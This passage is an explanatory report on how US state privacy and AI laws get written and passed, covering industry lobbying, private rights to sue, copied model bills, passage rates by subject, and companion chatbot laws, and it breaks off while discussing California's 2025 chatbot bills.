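State Senator Dave Marsden, the chief sponsor of Virginia's privacy law, told Feathers and Ng (2022), in *Tech Industry Groups Are Watering Down Attempts at Privacy Regulation*, that an Amazon lobbyist wrote the first draft. He defended working with business because "there wasn't anybody else trying to write anything." Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections*, a separate investigation based on confidential company documents, also reported that Amazon wrote the bill and had increased its political donations in Virginia tenfold over five years.

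According to the same documents, Amazon had killed or weakened privacy protections in more than three dozen bills across 25 states. That figure comes from Amazon employees describing their own successes, and they had a reason to take credit for defeating bills that might have failed anyway.

Feathers and Ng, writing for the nonprofit newsroom The Markup, reviewed testimony and lobbying records from the 31 states that had considered privacy bills since 2021. They counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms representing five large technology companies and two industry groups. Many states don't require lobbyists to report which bills they try to influence, so many of the 445 may have worked on other subjects. In Colorado, which does require it, 15 lobbyists for the five companies reported working on the state's 2021 privacy bill.

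Utah's privacy law began in late 2019, when a lawyer for technology companies in California called State Senator Kirk Cullimore and said his clients wanted "bright lines" about what they could do in Utah. The lawyer sent suggested text, and Cullimore introduced it. A lobbyist for the State Privacy and Security Coalition, an industry group, later helped with a substitute version, which the governor signed in March 2022. Consumer Reports was the only advocacy group that asked for stronger protections at the public hearings.

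The same coalition asked Hawaii's legislators to reject a privacy bill because it differed too much from Virginia's. In Connecticut, Senate Majority Leader Bob Duff introduced a bill with a private right of action in 2020. He said lobbyists hired to defeat it filled the hearing room. The bill failed, and so did a new version the next year. The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* (2021) reports that the groups opposing Duff's bill then promoted one based on Virginia's text. Connecticut passed a privacy law in 2022 without a private right of action.

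Some experts who advised legislators also had ties to the industry. Marsden relied on the Future of Privacy Forum for neutral answers, but Feathers and Ng found that technology companies made up more than 75% of its listed funders. The group replied that large technology companies provided only a small percentage of its money and that donors didn't set its policy agenda.

All this shows that companies supplied text and lobbied for it, but it's harder to show that their lobbying caused the laws to pass. Feathers and Ng write that the secrecy of lobbying makes its effect impossible to quantify. Davis (2024) reported that in Maine, a strict privacy bill and a rival bill that business groups preferred both failed in 2024. Industry support may help a bill by removing its strongest opponents, but the bill still needs legislators who want to pass it.

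Companies also failed to get some of what they wanted. Feathers and Ng list three industry goals: no private lawsuits, a narrow definition of selling data, and no duty to honor a browser setting that opts a person out on every website. Many states now require companies to honor those settings, according to Byte Back, but the ban on private lawsuits has survived in nearly every state. Connecticut has amended its law several times, most recently in 2026, and Vermont used the stronger 2025 version as a model. A weak privacy law can therefore lead to a stronger one, at least when legislators are willing to revisit it.

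### How many states have a privacy law?

Twenty states had passed a consumer privacy law by August 2024, according to Freshfields' *US state consumer privacy laws are expanding*. After a lull in 2025, Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont brought the total to 24 in 2026. The first three have Republican trifectas, while Vermont has a Democratic legislature and a Republican governor.

Some organizations count 23 because they leave out Florida's law, which applies only to companies that have more than $1 billion in annual revenue and meet other conditions, such as running a large app store. A few of the laws haven't taken effect yet, including Vermont's, which starts in January 2028.

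*The Tech Industry Playbook* (2025), from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), classifies the laws in 17 states as "industry-drafted." That label is probably too broad if it suggests that companies wrote all 17. A legislator can borrow Virginia's text without hearing from a lobbyist, because it is available and other states have passed it.

### Does a right to sue kill a privacy bill?

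No state has passed a comprehensive privacy law with a general private right of action. Most privacy bills without one fail too, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that the provision causes bills to fail. Bills that nearly passed and narrower laws that did let people sue are more useful evidence.

| Proposal | Could individuals sue? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington health data bill, 2023 | Yes | Became law |
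| Maryland privacy bill, 2024 | No | Became law |
| Vermont privacy bill, 2024 | Yes, in limited cases | Vetoed |
| Vermont privacy bill, 2026 | No | Became law |
| Vermont genetic testing bill, 2026 | Yes, after giving notice | Became law |
| Massachusetts House privacy bill, 2026 | Yes, against large data holders | Passed the House; no final law by mid-October |

Vermont provides the closest comparison because the same governor considered two privacy bills. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Veto in Vermont* (2024) explains that the 2024 bill let people sue only data brokers and companies that handled data on at least 100,000 Vermont residents a year, or about 15% of the population. People could sue only if the violation involved sensitive data.

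Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed the bill that June. In a letter to the House clerk, Scott (2024) wrote that the right to sue would make Vermont "a national outlier." He acknowledged that the provision was narrow but said it was frightening small businesses. He also objected to the bill's complexity and its rules on children's online safety. Courts had already blocked similar rules in California, and he wanted Vermont to wait for a decision in that case. He suggested that Vermont copy Connecticut's law instead.

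Attorney General Charity Clark disputed his first point, noting that Vermonters had been able to sue under the state's general consumer protection law since 1967 (Clark, 2024). An earlier version of the privacy bill had offered fixed damages, as Illinois does, but the final version covered only actual losses. If a company illegally sold a person's location history, she would have recovered nothing unless she could show a loss.

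The House voted 128–17 to override the veto. The Senate voted 14–15, six votes short of the 20 needed, according to EPIC's *Vermont Senate Fails to Override Vermont Data Privacy Act Veto* (2024). The legislature overrode six other vetoes that day, so its members were clearly willing to defy the governor. The Vermont Chamber of Commerce's *Senators Listen to Vermont Businesses, Uphold Veto on Data Privacy* credits local businesses with persuading senators.

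Vermont then passed the children's rules as a separate law in 2025 and a new privacy bill in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum ranks the 2026 law among the broadest in the country, so complexity apparently didn't keep it from passing. Legislators had dropped the right to sue, which fits the theory that this right had blocked the earlier bill. But they had also dropped that bill's strict limits on collecting data and its ban on selling sensitive data. EPIC and Consumer Reports urged them to reject the new version as too weak.

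Maryland's 2024 privacy law strictly limits data collection and bans the sale of sensitive data, but it doesn't create a private right to sue. It passed even though companies disliked those limits, which suggests that the right to sue was the harder provision to pass in Vermont. The comparison is imperfect because Maryland had a Democratic governor and Vermont had a Republican one.

Washington's 2023 health data law shows that a right to sue can pass. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers, and legislators took up the bill soon after the Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion. Supporters could point to the specific danger that data from a phone app might reveal someone's abortion. Nevada passed a similar law that year without a right to sue.

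Andrew Kingman, a lawyer who has represented the State Privacy and Security Coalition, called the Washington law "BIPA 2.0," after the Illinois act's initials, in the title of an article listed on his IAPP page. The comparison is partly fair, because Washington's definition of health data includes biometric data. But people sue under Washington's general consumer protection law, which requires plaintiffs to show an injury to their business or property and doesn't offer a fixed $1,000 per violation.

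Vermont's genetic testing law has a similar design. A customer who believes a company has misused her DNA sample must notify the company and give it 30 days to fix the problem before suing. Both laws cover one kind of sensitive data, so most businesses have little reason to oppose them, whereas a general privacy law affects stores, banks, hospitals and advertisers.

In Massachusetts, representatives voted 146–0 in June 2026 for a privacy bill that would let individuals sue large data holders. Representative Tricia Farley-Bouvier described this as a way to protect small businesses while being tougher on big technology companies (WBUR, *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill*, 2026). The Senate had passed its own version 40–0 in September 2025. The final text was still unsettled in October 2026, when *To maximize consumer protection* (Suresh, 2026) argued that it should let individuals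 sue. If the two chambers don't agree before the session ends in early January 2027, the bill will fail.

These cases suggest that a right to sue makes a comprehensive privacy bill much harder to enact, though a bill with one can still pass a chamber. Supporters of the right often lose in the final negotiations, when a governor or the other chamber can insist on removing it.

### The argument over who should enforce privacy laws

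Companies mainly object that private lawsuits can cost far more than the harm they address. An employer facing a possible $50 million judgment may settle even if it has a good defense, because losing would bankrupt it. Lawyers can collect large fees from a settlement while each worker receives a small payment. Advertising groups argued that Vermont's bill would "benefit opportunistic trial lawyers," according to MediaPost's *Vermont Senate Fails To Override Governor's Veto Of Privacy Bill*.

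Local businesses also worry about laws aimed at much larger companies. New England Public Media (2025) reported that many Vermont businesses feared being hurt by the fight against Big Tech. In Maine, the retailer L.L. Bean became a prominent opponent of the stricter bill. According to EPIC's *State Lawmakers Testify About Industry Influence on Privacy Bills in Vermont Hearing*, the bill's sponsor said that national lobbying groups had organized well-known local companies to speak for them. Companies that cooperate with a national campaign may also have real concerns about their own costs.

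Advocates reply that a privacy right means little if nobody enforces it. An attorney general has to choose among cases on fraud, housing, medicine and other subjects. Many state privacy laws give a company 30 to 60 days to fix a violation before it faces a penalty, so it may risk little by waiting for the state to complain. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Lawmakers should finish what they started* points out that people there can already sue under the state's consumer protection law.

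The Texas and Illinois laws support parts of both arguments. Texas waited 13 years to bring its first biometric case, then won a larger settlement from Meta than Illinois residents had won from Facebook. State enforcement can therefore be severe, but it may reach only a few large companies. The Illinois lawsuits reached many ordinary employers, including some whose violation was a missing consent form.

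Legislators can reduce the risk of excessive damages without removing the right to sue. They can limit each person to one recovery, as Illinois now does, or allow suits only against large companies and only for actual losses, as Vermont tried to do in 2024. Advertising groups still opposed the Vermont bill, perhaps because they doubted that these limits would work or feared that other states would copy the right to sue and later remove the limits. The bill's sponsor, Monique Priestley, wrote in *Big Tech Tried to Kill My State's Privacy Bill* that its supporters knew it could influence future state and national efforts.

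Vermont's 2026 law makes the attorney general the only enforcer, but legislators added a statement that they will consider letting individuals sue if the office doesn't get enough money to enforce it.

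## Do copied bills pass more often?

The best national counts suggest that a copied bill has roughly the same chance of becoming law as any other. Most bills of both kinds fail, although Virginia's privacy text spread to many other states. Copying makes a bill much easier to introduce, so a group that offers the same text in thirty states may end up with several laws even if most of its bills die in committee.

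### Why legislators borrow text

A bill needs research, legal drafting and witnesses to defend it at a hearing. California's legislators have staff for much of this work, but a part-time legislator in a small state may have little help. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, argues that companies gain influence by supplying that help, mainly to legislators who already agree with them.

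His main example is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), where conservative state legislators and companies write model bills together. About 2,000 legislators, roughly a third of the national total, belonged at the time. They paid $50 a year, while companies paid between $7,000 and $25,000. ALEC also answers legislators' research questions and provides witnesses for their hearings. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator who later became governor, recalled that he would take ideas home from ALEC meetings, "disguise them a little bit" and present them as his own.

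Hertel-Fernandez used an internal ALEC list of the 231 state laws based on its model bills in 1995. His statistical model predicts about 14 such laws in a state whose legislators spent the least time on policy, and about two where they spent the most. Conservative states also enacted more of them. These results show where ALEC's bills became law, but not whether they passed more often than other bills. California's legislators introduced 41 ALEC bills that year, more than in any state except Illinois, but the state ranked near the bottom for enactments.

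Legislators also copy laws from other states. Political scientists call this spread of a policy or its wording diffusion. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) compared the texts of nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that had spread this way. It scored each new law from 0 to 100 by how closely its words matched those of the most similar earlier law. Its model predicts a score about 21 points higher in New Hampshire, which has the least professional legislature, than in California, which has the most. A lack of money for staff seemed the most likely reason, but that result didn't hold in one of the paper's checks.

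Copying can also spread mistakes. Hansen and colleagues describe a Missouri bill that cited the wrong federal statute because legislators had copied the error from an ALEC model bill. The governor vetoed it.

Legislators don't always know that they are copying. For a 2019 investigation of copied bills by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors. Half said they knew the text came from a model bill. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania Republican, had signed on to 72 copied bills, more than any other state legislator, and said he was stunned to learn it. Pennsylvania legislators often decide whether to co-sponsor a bill after reading a short memo that doesn't include its text.

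### Who writes the model AI bills

Workday, which sells software for hiring and managing employees, wrote one of the best-known model AI bills. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* found language from a confidential Workday draft in six states' bills in early 2024. The company said it had not lobbied on AI in two of those states, Illinois and Rhode Island.

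Civil rights groups and unions write model bills too. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law released its Online Civil Rights Act in December 2023. The Communications Workers of America, a union, recommends bills on AI in the workplace and warns legislators about Workday's bills (CWA, 2026). ALEC finished a Model State Artificial Intelligence Act in August 2024 and now offers a collection, the *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026).

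Legislators also share bill text with each other. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, led a group of legislators from many states who wanted similar AI bills. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that it helped convene a multistate group of AI policymakers. A Workday executive presented the company's ideas to Maroney's group in March 2024, according to The Record. A company's wording could therefore enter a Connecticut bill, and a sponsor in another state could copy it without ever having spoken to the company.

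### How often copied bills become law

Three counts give both the number of copied bills and the number that became law.

| Count | Copied bills introduced | Became law | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALEC's own count, 2009 | 826 | 115 | 14% |
| Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, 1995–2013 | 10,370 | 1,573 | 15% |
| USA Today and the Arizona Republic, 2010–2018 | At least 10,000 | More than 2,100 | About 21% |

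The second count allows the fairest comparison with other bills. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin trained software to find state bills that shared language or ideas with nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a leading business group. These bills made up about 0.8% of all bills introduced and 0.7% of all bills enacted, so they passed slightly less often than other bills.

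Those shares imply that about 17% of all bills became law, compared with 15% of the copied ones. Because both shares are rounded, the real gap could be anywhere from near zero to about four percentage points. Either way, the data gives no sign that business groups' text helped a typical bill pass.

The newspapers' 21% is harder to interpret. It falls between the two estimates for all state bills, under 15% and over 30%. The Center for Public Integrity explains that reporters collected model bills from interest groups' websites, news coverage and interviews, then compared them with nearly a million bills. Some of the model bills were fairly uncontroversial, such as those making it easier for members of the military to vote. Including these would raise the passage rate, as budgets do in the AI counts.

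Bills that return year after year lower the share of bills that pass. After Arizona created a school voucher program in 2011, legislators in 19 other states considered 93 nearly identical proposals, and five of those states passed one. That is more than a quarter of the states, but if each passed only one bill, about 5% of the proposals passed. A group that wants laws in many states might be quite satisfied with that share of states.

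A higher passage rate for copied bills wouldn't prove that copying helps. Interest groups probably spend more effort in states where they expect to win, which would make their bills look successful. On the other hand, Hertel-Fernandez found that ALEC's bills were more likely to be sponsored by junior legislators without leadership positions, who have less power to get a bill through committee. A better test would compare copied and original bills on the same subject, from similar sponsors, in the same committee.

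### How researchers detect copying

Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, searched about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015 with a method that biologists developed to compare genes. It finds long passages that match word for word except for small differences. For example, an Alaska bill and a North Carolina bill both add a new article called "compact for a balanced budget," but it is article 6 in one and article 80 in the other. The method can skip the number and continue the match.

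Researchers found that Republicans' bills resembled those of Republicans in other states more than Democrats' bills resembled each other. That fits ALEC's role in distributing model bills, although legislators who agree on policy may also write similar bills on their own.

The most detailed study of copying in AI bills comes from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, which released it in January 2026. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, looked for text from the Workday, Lawyers' Committee and ALEC model bills. The method had four main steps:

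1. They used keywords to find 1,804 AI bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. Of these, 1,564 were state bills and 240 were federal. They left out budget bills.
2. They split each bill, and each model bill, into sentences and kept those with at least ten words.
3. They compared the sentences and gave each pair a similarity score, based on how many characters a computer would have to insert or delete to turn one into the other.
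4. They flagged a bill if at least ten sentences from the model bill scored 80% or higher.

One of Workday's definitions shows how the scoring works. As quoted by The Record, it limits the rules to software that a company designs and sells, or deliberately alters, to serve as "the controlling factor in making a consequential decision." California's AB 331, a 2023 bill on automated decisions, opens its definition with the same words as Workday's but continues "make, or be a controlling factor in making, consequential decisions," according to AGORA's *AB-331 Automated decision tools*.

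Turning Workday's phrase into California's means adding 13 characters and deleting 5, including spaces and commas. Including the opening words they share, the two phrases have 264 characters in total, so the 18 changes are about 7% of the total and the score is about 93%. The researchers' software compares whole sentences and looks for the best partial match, so its score could differ a little. This would count as one matching sentence, and the bill would need nine more.

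The phrase determines which software the law covers. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told The Record that it "creates a loophole that swallows the entire law," because an employer can say that a person made the final decision. Workday replied that the law should treat software that controls a decision differently from software that advises an informed person.

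The match doesn't show who copied whom. AB 331 dates from 2023, and The Record made Workday's draft public in March 2024. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the company may have shared its text earlier, or that some of the 2023 bills may have influenced the draft.

### Few AI bills match the model bills

The search found only 25 matches.

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where the matching bills were |
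|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York, Washington |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | California, Illinois, New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island, Washington |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas, Utah |

That is about 1.4% of the 1,804 bills. The newspapers' investigation found copying in about 1% of bills on all subjects, so copying may be no more common in AI bills than in others. But the newspapers checked against a much larger collection of model bills, and a similar search of AI bills might find more copying.

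The count also misses some copying. The researchers shortened 245 long bills to the passages around their AI keywords, keeping an average of 23% of the text, so they couldn't detect copying elsewhere in those bills. They also used only the latest version of each bill, so a bill introduced with Workday's text might not match if a committee later replaced that text.

The number of copied bills found depends on the threshold for a match. Connecticut's 2024 AI bill fell short of the ten matching sentences required, although Maroney told The Record that he had considered Workday's ideas, and The Record found key language in his bill that was nearly identical to the company's. According to CWA, the Center for Democracy and Technology counted "Workday bills" in at least 11 states, including Connecticut, in a union presentation. Pham and colleagues found matches in six states.

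Software that compares meaning could catch bills that reword a model bill. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) uses this approach to score AI policy documents on 31 features. However, similar meaning would be weaker evidence of copying than matching text, because two legislators are much more likely to arrive at the same rule independently than to write the same ten long sentences by chance.

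### Did any of the matching bills pass?

Pham and colleagues didn't report how many of the 25 became law, but the Workday matches probably did badly. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI discrimination in May 2024, according to R Street's *AI Policy Contagion*, so none of the six bills The Record had found could have passed before then. Colorado's bill was not among the matches. In 2025, Virginia's bill went further than any other of this type, but the governor vetoed it.

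The number of Workday matches then fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. Most legislatures do much of their work by mid-April, so the shorter period probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Pham and colleagues suggest that news coverage and opposition from advocates made the text less attractive. Legislators may also have started borrowing from Colorado's law, which gave those who wanted to regulate hiring software an alternative to a company's draft. Colorado's law covers AI that is a "substantial factor" in a decision, which is broader than Workday's "controlling factor."

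In the Utah match, the model bill may have copied the law. The *CNTR AISLE Framework V1* (2025), from CNTR at Brown University, dates the final text of Utah's SB 149 to March 13, 2024, and ALEC's model bill to August 30. Utah enacted SB 149 that spring. If SB 149 was the Utah bill that matched, ALEC's text can't have helped it pass.

### Copying a draft or copying a law

Another state's law has already passed through the whole legislative process, while an interest group's draft may never have gone before a committee. Opponents have had a chance to point out the law's problems, and the sponsor of a copied bill can tell colleagues that another state accepted it. After a few years, there may also be evidence about what the law costs and whether it works.

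Copying a law also lets legislators change the parts that don't suit their state. Hansen and colleagues give the example of "safe haven" laws, which let a parent give up a newborn safely. Indiana's 2000 law scored 71 out of 100 for similarity to the one Texas had passed a year earlier, but it set a lower age limit for the child and protected the identity of the person who left the baby.

It's hard to tell how much an earlier law improves a bill's chances. Hansen and colleagues found that states were more likely to adopt a policy if a neighboring state already had it, or if an interest group had written a model bill for it. But all 12 policies they studied had spread to several states, so the study can't show how many model bills never became law, or how many states passed a law that no other state copied. Parinandi and colleagues found no such effect from neighbors for early AI laws.

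### Why some model bills spread

Model bills on other subjects have had very different results. The Center for Public Integrity investigation followed the first three in this table, and the National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills* describes the fourth.

| Model bill | Main source | States with a bill | States with a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to experimental drugs for dying patients ("Right to Try") | Goldwater Institute | At least 41 | 41 |
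| New steps before asbestos victims can sue | ALEC | At least 32 | 12 |
| Penalties for disrupting campus speakers | Goldwater Institute | 13 | 2 |
| Permission to sell recalled used cars, with disclosure | A car dealers' trade group | 11 | 2, with bills pending in 4 more |

Who wrote a model bill doesn't explain these differences very well. The Goldwater Institute, a conservative group in Arizona, wrote both the most successful bill in the table and one of the least successful. Its chief executive said the group gave up on another model bill, which would have limited occupational licensing, because so many people came out to oppose it.

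Money doesn't explain these results well either. A hospital company backed Right to Try and helped pay for focus groups to test the name. But insurers with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake backed the asbestos bill, which became law in far fewer states.

The subject seems to matter more, mainly because it determines who will oppose the bill. Right to Try let legislators help dying patients with little burden on anyone else. A medical ethicist told reporters that it addressed a problem that didn't exist, since federal regulators already approved more than 90% of requests for experimental drugs. The asbestos bill put people with mesothelioma at a clear disadvantage, because it could delay their lawsuits for months and many die within a year of diagnosis. Colorado's legislators rejected it twice.

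Maroney's work in Connecticut offers a rough test of how much the sponsor matters. He was the lead sponsor of the state's privacy law and organized legislators from other states to pass similar ones. He then used the same approach for AI. Many states copied the privacy text, but his broad AI bill didn't become law in 2024 or 2025. Both efforts had the same sponsor and much the same methods, so these can't explain the different results.

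Support and opposition from other businesses may be part of the explanation. Several large technology companies backed the privacy text. Workday had some allies too, including Microsoft, which supported California's 2024 bill on automated decisions. But nineteen business associations, led by the state's Chamber of Commerce, opposed AB 331, the 2023 bill with the "controlling factor" language, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Workday sells hiring software, while the Chamber's members include companies that would have to follow the rules when they used it.

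### Are bad AI laws contagious?

R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that badly designed AI rules spread from state to state before anyone knows whether they work. It notes that legislators in Texas and South Carolina took up Colorado's approach to AI discrimination, and that an "AI Bill of Rights" proposal in Florida inspired one in Louisiana. It also reports more than 50 proposals on algorithmic pricing in 2025. It argues that this leaves companies that operate nationally with a confusing set of rules.

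The 25 matches don't refute this argument, because Pham and colleagues compared bills with three model bills, while R Street is mostly concerned about states copying each other's ideas. A Louisiana bill inspired by Florida's would not appear in their count unless both used text from one of the three model bills. To measure that kind of copying, researchers would have to compare the 1,804 bills with one another, as Linder and colleagues did for state bills in general.

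But most of R Street's examples are proposals. Legislators resisted the Florida plan despite the governor's support, and most of the 2025 bills on high-risk AI never moved past introduction. If ten legislatures consider the same idea and only one enacts it, companies face one new law. Stronger examples include New York's decision to follow California in regulating the most advanced AI models.

R Street supports copying some bills. It recommends ALEC's model bills and praises "right to compute" laws, which require the government to have a compelling reason for restricting AI and computing. Montana has passed one, and legislators in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Dakota and South Carolina have considered others. These bills could spread the same way as the ones R Street opposes.

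The argument is most persuasive for laws that other states copy before the first state has tried them. When Colorado's governor signed the 2024 AI act, he warned that it would create a complex set of duties for companies. Legislators there spent the next two years trying to narrow and delay it, while legislators elsewhere introduced bills based on the original.

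## Which kinds of AI bill pass?

AI bills pass most often when they set rules for the government's own use of the technology. Bills that would make companies in many industries check their AI for discrimination have passed much less often. Colorado passed the first such law in 2024 and cut it back two years later, and similar bills in other states failed or became much weaker. Over the same period, more than a dozen states passed laws on companion chatbots, AI programs that act like a friend or romantic partner.

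### Passage rates by subject

Denford and colleagues sorted 386 AI bills from 2025 into three themes. By October 20, states had enacted 44 of the 114 bills on "responsible governance," or 38.6%. These bills mostly concern how public agencies manage AI. The rate was 15.5% for bills on transparency and trust, the largest group, and lowest for bills that protect individuals, for example by limiting the use of AI in health care decisions.

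Denford and colleagues suspect that governance bills meet little ideological resistance because good management is an ordinary part of a state's job. These bills also cost private companies very little. If a state orders its agencies to list the AI systems they use, a company that sells hiring software has almost nothing to object to. Bills that set up a task force to study AI are similar in both respects and probably pass fairly often too, although published tallies rarely count them separately.

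The themes may be closer than these rates suggest, because most of the bills were still active when the researchers counted them.

| Theme | Passed | Still active | Failed | Share passed, leaving out active bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible governance | 38.6% | 56% | 5% | 88% |
| Transparency and trust | 15.5% | 80% | about 4.5% | about 78% |

Leaving out the active bills shrinks the gap from 23 percentage points to about 10. But it makes both groups look too successful, since failing bills usually stay active until they expire. The rates with active bills included, 38.6% and 15.5%, are probably closer to the final ones, because most legislatures had adjourned by October.

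Counts for narrower subjects are hard to compare because they cover different dates. Denford and colleagues cite an earlier Brookings count, from mid-2025, in which the most common bills were bans on sexual deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse. None had become law, although few legislators would want to vote against one. Employment was the only subject on which governors had signed a significant share of the bills.

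States had passed deepfake laws before 2025, so some of the new bills may have seemed less urgent. According to IAPP, several states ban AI-generated images of candidates during election season, while others allow them if they are labeled. Babwah Brennen found that by July 2026, legislators in both parties were increasingly passing laws on sexual deepfakes.

Health insurance bills have also done better recently. In the first half of 2026, states enacted at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI, including in Republican-led Iowa and Democratic-led Washington. Many such bills require a qualified person to review a claim before the insurer denies it. Denford and colleagues had thought legislators were struggling to balance the interests of insurers and patients. The passage rate can't be calculated without a count of the bills introduced, but the six laws show that legislators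 in both parties will regulate a powerful industry's use of AI.

### The broad laws against AI discrimination

The broad anti-discrimination bills each cover "high-risk" AI in hiring, lending, housing and medical care. The Connecticut Senate passed one of the first, Democrat James Maroney's SB 2, in 2024. The House never voted on it because Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, had threatened a veto.

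Colorado enacted a similar bill that May. Under the law as signed, a large employer that used software to rank job applicants would have had to tell applicants about the software and check it for discrimination every year. Rejected applicants would have been entitled to an explanation and, where feasible, an appeal to a human reviewer. The software's developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and give the employer the information it needed for its checks.

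Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so it didn't include the private right of action that has stopped many privacy bills. Technology companies and business groups still opposed it, largely because of its cost to small companies.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill despite his doubts, and a panel of experts then met to recommend changes. In the last days of the 2025 session, several senators, including the law's original sponsor, introduced amendments based on the panel's work. IAPP reports that the amendments would have softened the requirements and given companies more time to comply, with the longest extensions for small organizations. The session ended before the legislature could vote on them.

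In a special session in August 2025, legislators delayed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026. In 2026 they revised the law, "significantly scaling back its scope," in Babwah Brennen's words. He calls that year a "near total collapse" for broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

Virginia's HB 2094 was similar to the Colorado law, with fewer requirements. Both chambers passed it in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it. He argued that its rules were too rigid for a fast-changing industry and would be hardest on small companies without large legal departments.

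Connecticut's Senate passed a new version of SB 2 the same year. IAPP considered it much broader than Colorado's law, even though the Senate had removed most of the original requirements. The House again ended its session without voting on the bill.

Texas state representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, first proposed a bill with duties much like Colorado's. In March 2025 he replaced it with HB 149, which dropped most of the duties on private companies and became law. It bans AI designed for purposes such as encouraging self-harm or producing sexual deepfakes of minors. It also bans government "social scoring," in which an agency rates people by their behavior.

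Texas's HB 149 also bans AI that violates existing discrimination laws, but its protection is much narrower than Colorado's was. If an employer's software ranked older applicants lower, the employer could have been liable under Colorado's original law for failing to take reasonable care. In Texas, the attorney general would have to show that the employer intended to discriminate, and the lower rankings alone wouldn't prove it.

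The Texas law gives companies other protections. The attorney general can demand records of how a company tests and monitors its AI, but the company has 60 days to fix a violation. A company that discovers its own violation can avoid prosecution if it follows a recognized set of risk management practices, such as the one published by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The governors of Connecticut, Colorado and Virginia resisted these bills. Two of the three were Democrats whose party controlled the legislature, so partisan conflict doesn't explain the failures very well.

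### How chatbot laws spread

California and New York passed the first two companion chatbot laws in 2025. In the first half of 2026, state legislators introduced more than 100 chatbot bills and enacted 14, according to Babwah Brennen.

That is a passage rate of less than 14%, no better than the usual rate for AI bills. Chatbot laws spread quickly because legislators in so many states introduced bills. In late August, the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 98 bills in 34 states. If the two counts are comparable, about 41% of the states that considered a chatbot bill had passed one. By November, the tracker listed about 126 bills in 37 states (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026).

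A narrower definition gives fewer laws. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven states with companion chatbot laws by June. Excluding California and New York leaves nine, or about 26% of the 34. Babwah Brennen's count of 14 may be higher because it includes some laws that he describes as "similar" to companion chatbot laws.

The 14 chatbot laws came from six states with Democratic trifectas and eight with Republican ones. That is about 38% of Democratic trifectas and 35% of Republican ones, so the parties passed these laws at almost the same rate. None came from the 11 states with divided government. If all fifty states had been equally likely to pass a chatbot law, the chance that none of the divided states would pass one would have been just under 2%.

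States weren't equally likely to pass one, however. Nevada, for example, has a divided government, but it also holds no regular session in even-numbered years. Divided government probably mattered in Arizona, where the Republican legislature passed HB 2311, a Republican-sponsored chatbot bill, and Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, vetoed it in June.

Several other bills that Gluck and Fryc list as inactive were less clearly failures. Washington's SB 5984 stopped after passing one chamber, but the state enacted HB 2225, which has nearly the same provisions. Hawaii enacted one chatbot bill while another stalled. Oklahoma is a better example of failure, because a Democrat and a Republican each got a chatbot bill through one chamber and neither bill became law.

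### What the chatbot laws require

The laws generally define a companion chatbot as a system that simulates an ongoing human relationship by remembering past conversations and continuing to discuss the user's personal life. Several states include a system only if it also asks personal or emotional questions without being prompted. Most of the laws exempt customer service bots, office software, virtual assistants and video game characters. These exemptions leave most businesses with no reason to oppose the bills.

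All of the laws that MultiState reviewed require a chatbot to remind users that it isn't human. Iowa requires a reminder every three hours for users of any age. Washington requires one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Idaho requires the three-hour reminders only for minors.

The laws also require chatbot operators to have a plan for users who mention suicide or self-harm, and to make a reasonable effort to direct them to help, such as the 988 crisis line. Georgia's and Washington's laws also cover eating disorders, and Connecticut's and Rhode Island's also cover threats to other people.

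Most of the laws also limit what chatbots can do with minors. Common rules prohibit sexual content, romantic role-play and attempts to make a child emotionally dependent. To apply these rules, a company has to know which users are children, and the parties disagree about this. Babwah Brennen found that bills with Republican support were more likely to include strong age verification and parental controls.

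States take three main approaches. Some require companies to check or estimate every user's age. Others apply the limits only when a company knows, or should reasonably believe, that a user is a minor. A third group applies certain limits to everyone, so companies don't have to check ages.

Age verification gives parents more certainty, but adults may have to show identification or have their faces scanned to use the same product. Legislators who support strict privacy laws may therefore hesitate to require it. Both parties have passed chatbot laws despite this disagreement, probably because each state can choose its own approach.

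### California's vetoes and signatures

California is the best place to compare similar AI bills because Governor Gavin Newsom acted on so many of them in 2025 and 2026.

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom considered two chatbot bills. SB 243 required reminders that the chatbot isn't human and a plan for users at risk of suicide. AB 1064 would have banned companion chatbots for children unless companies could ensure that the chatbots weren't foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 for each violation, according to Newsday.

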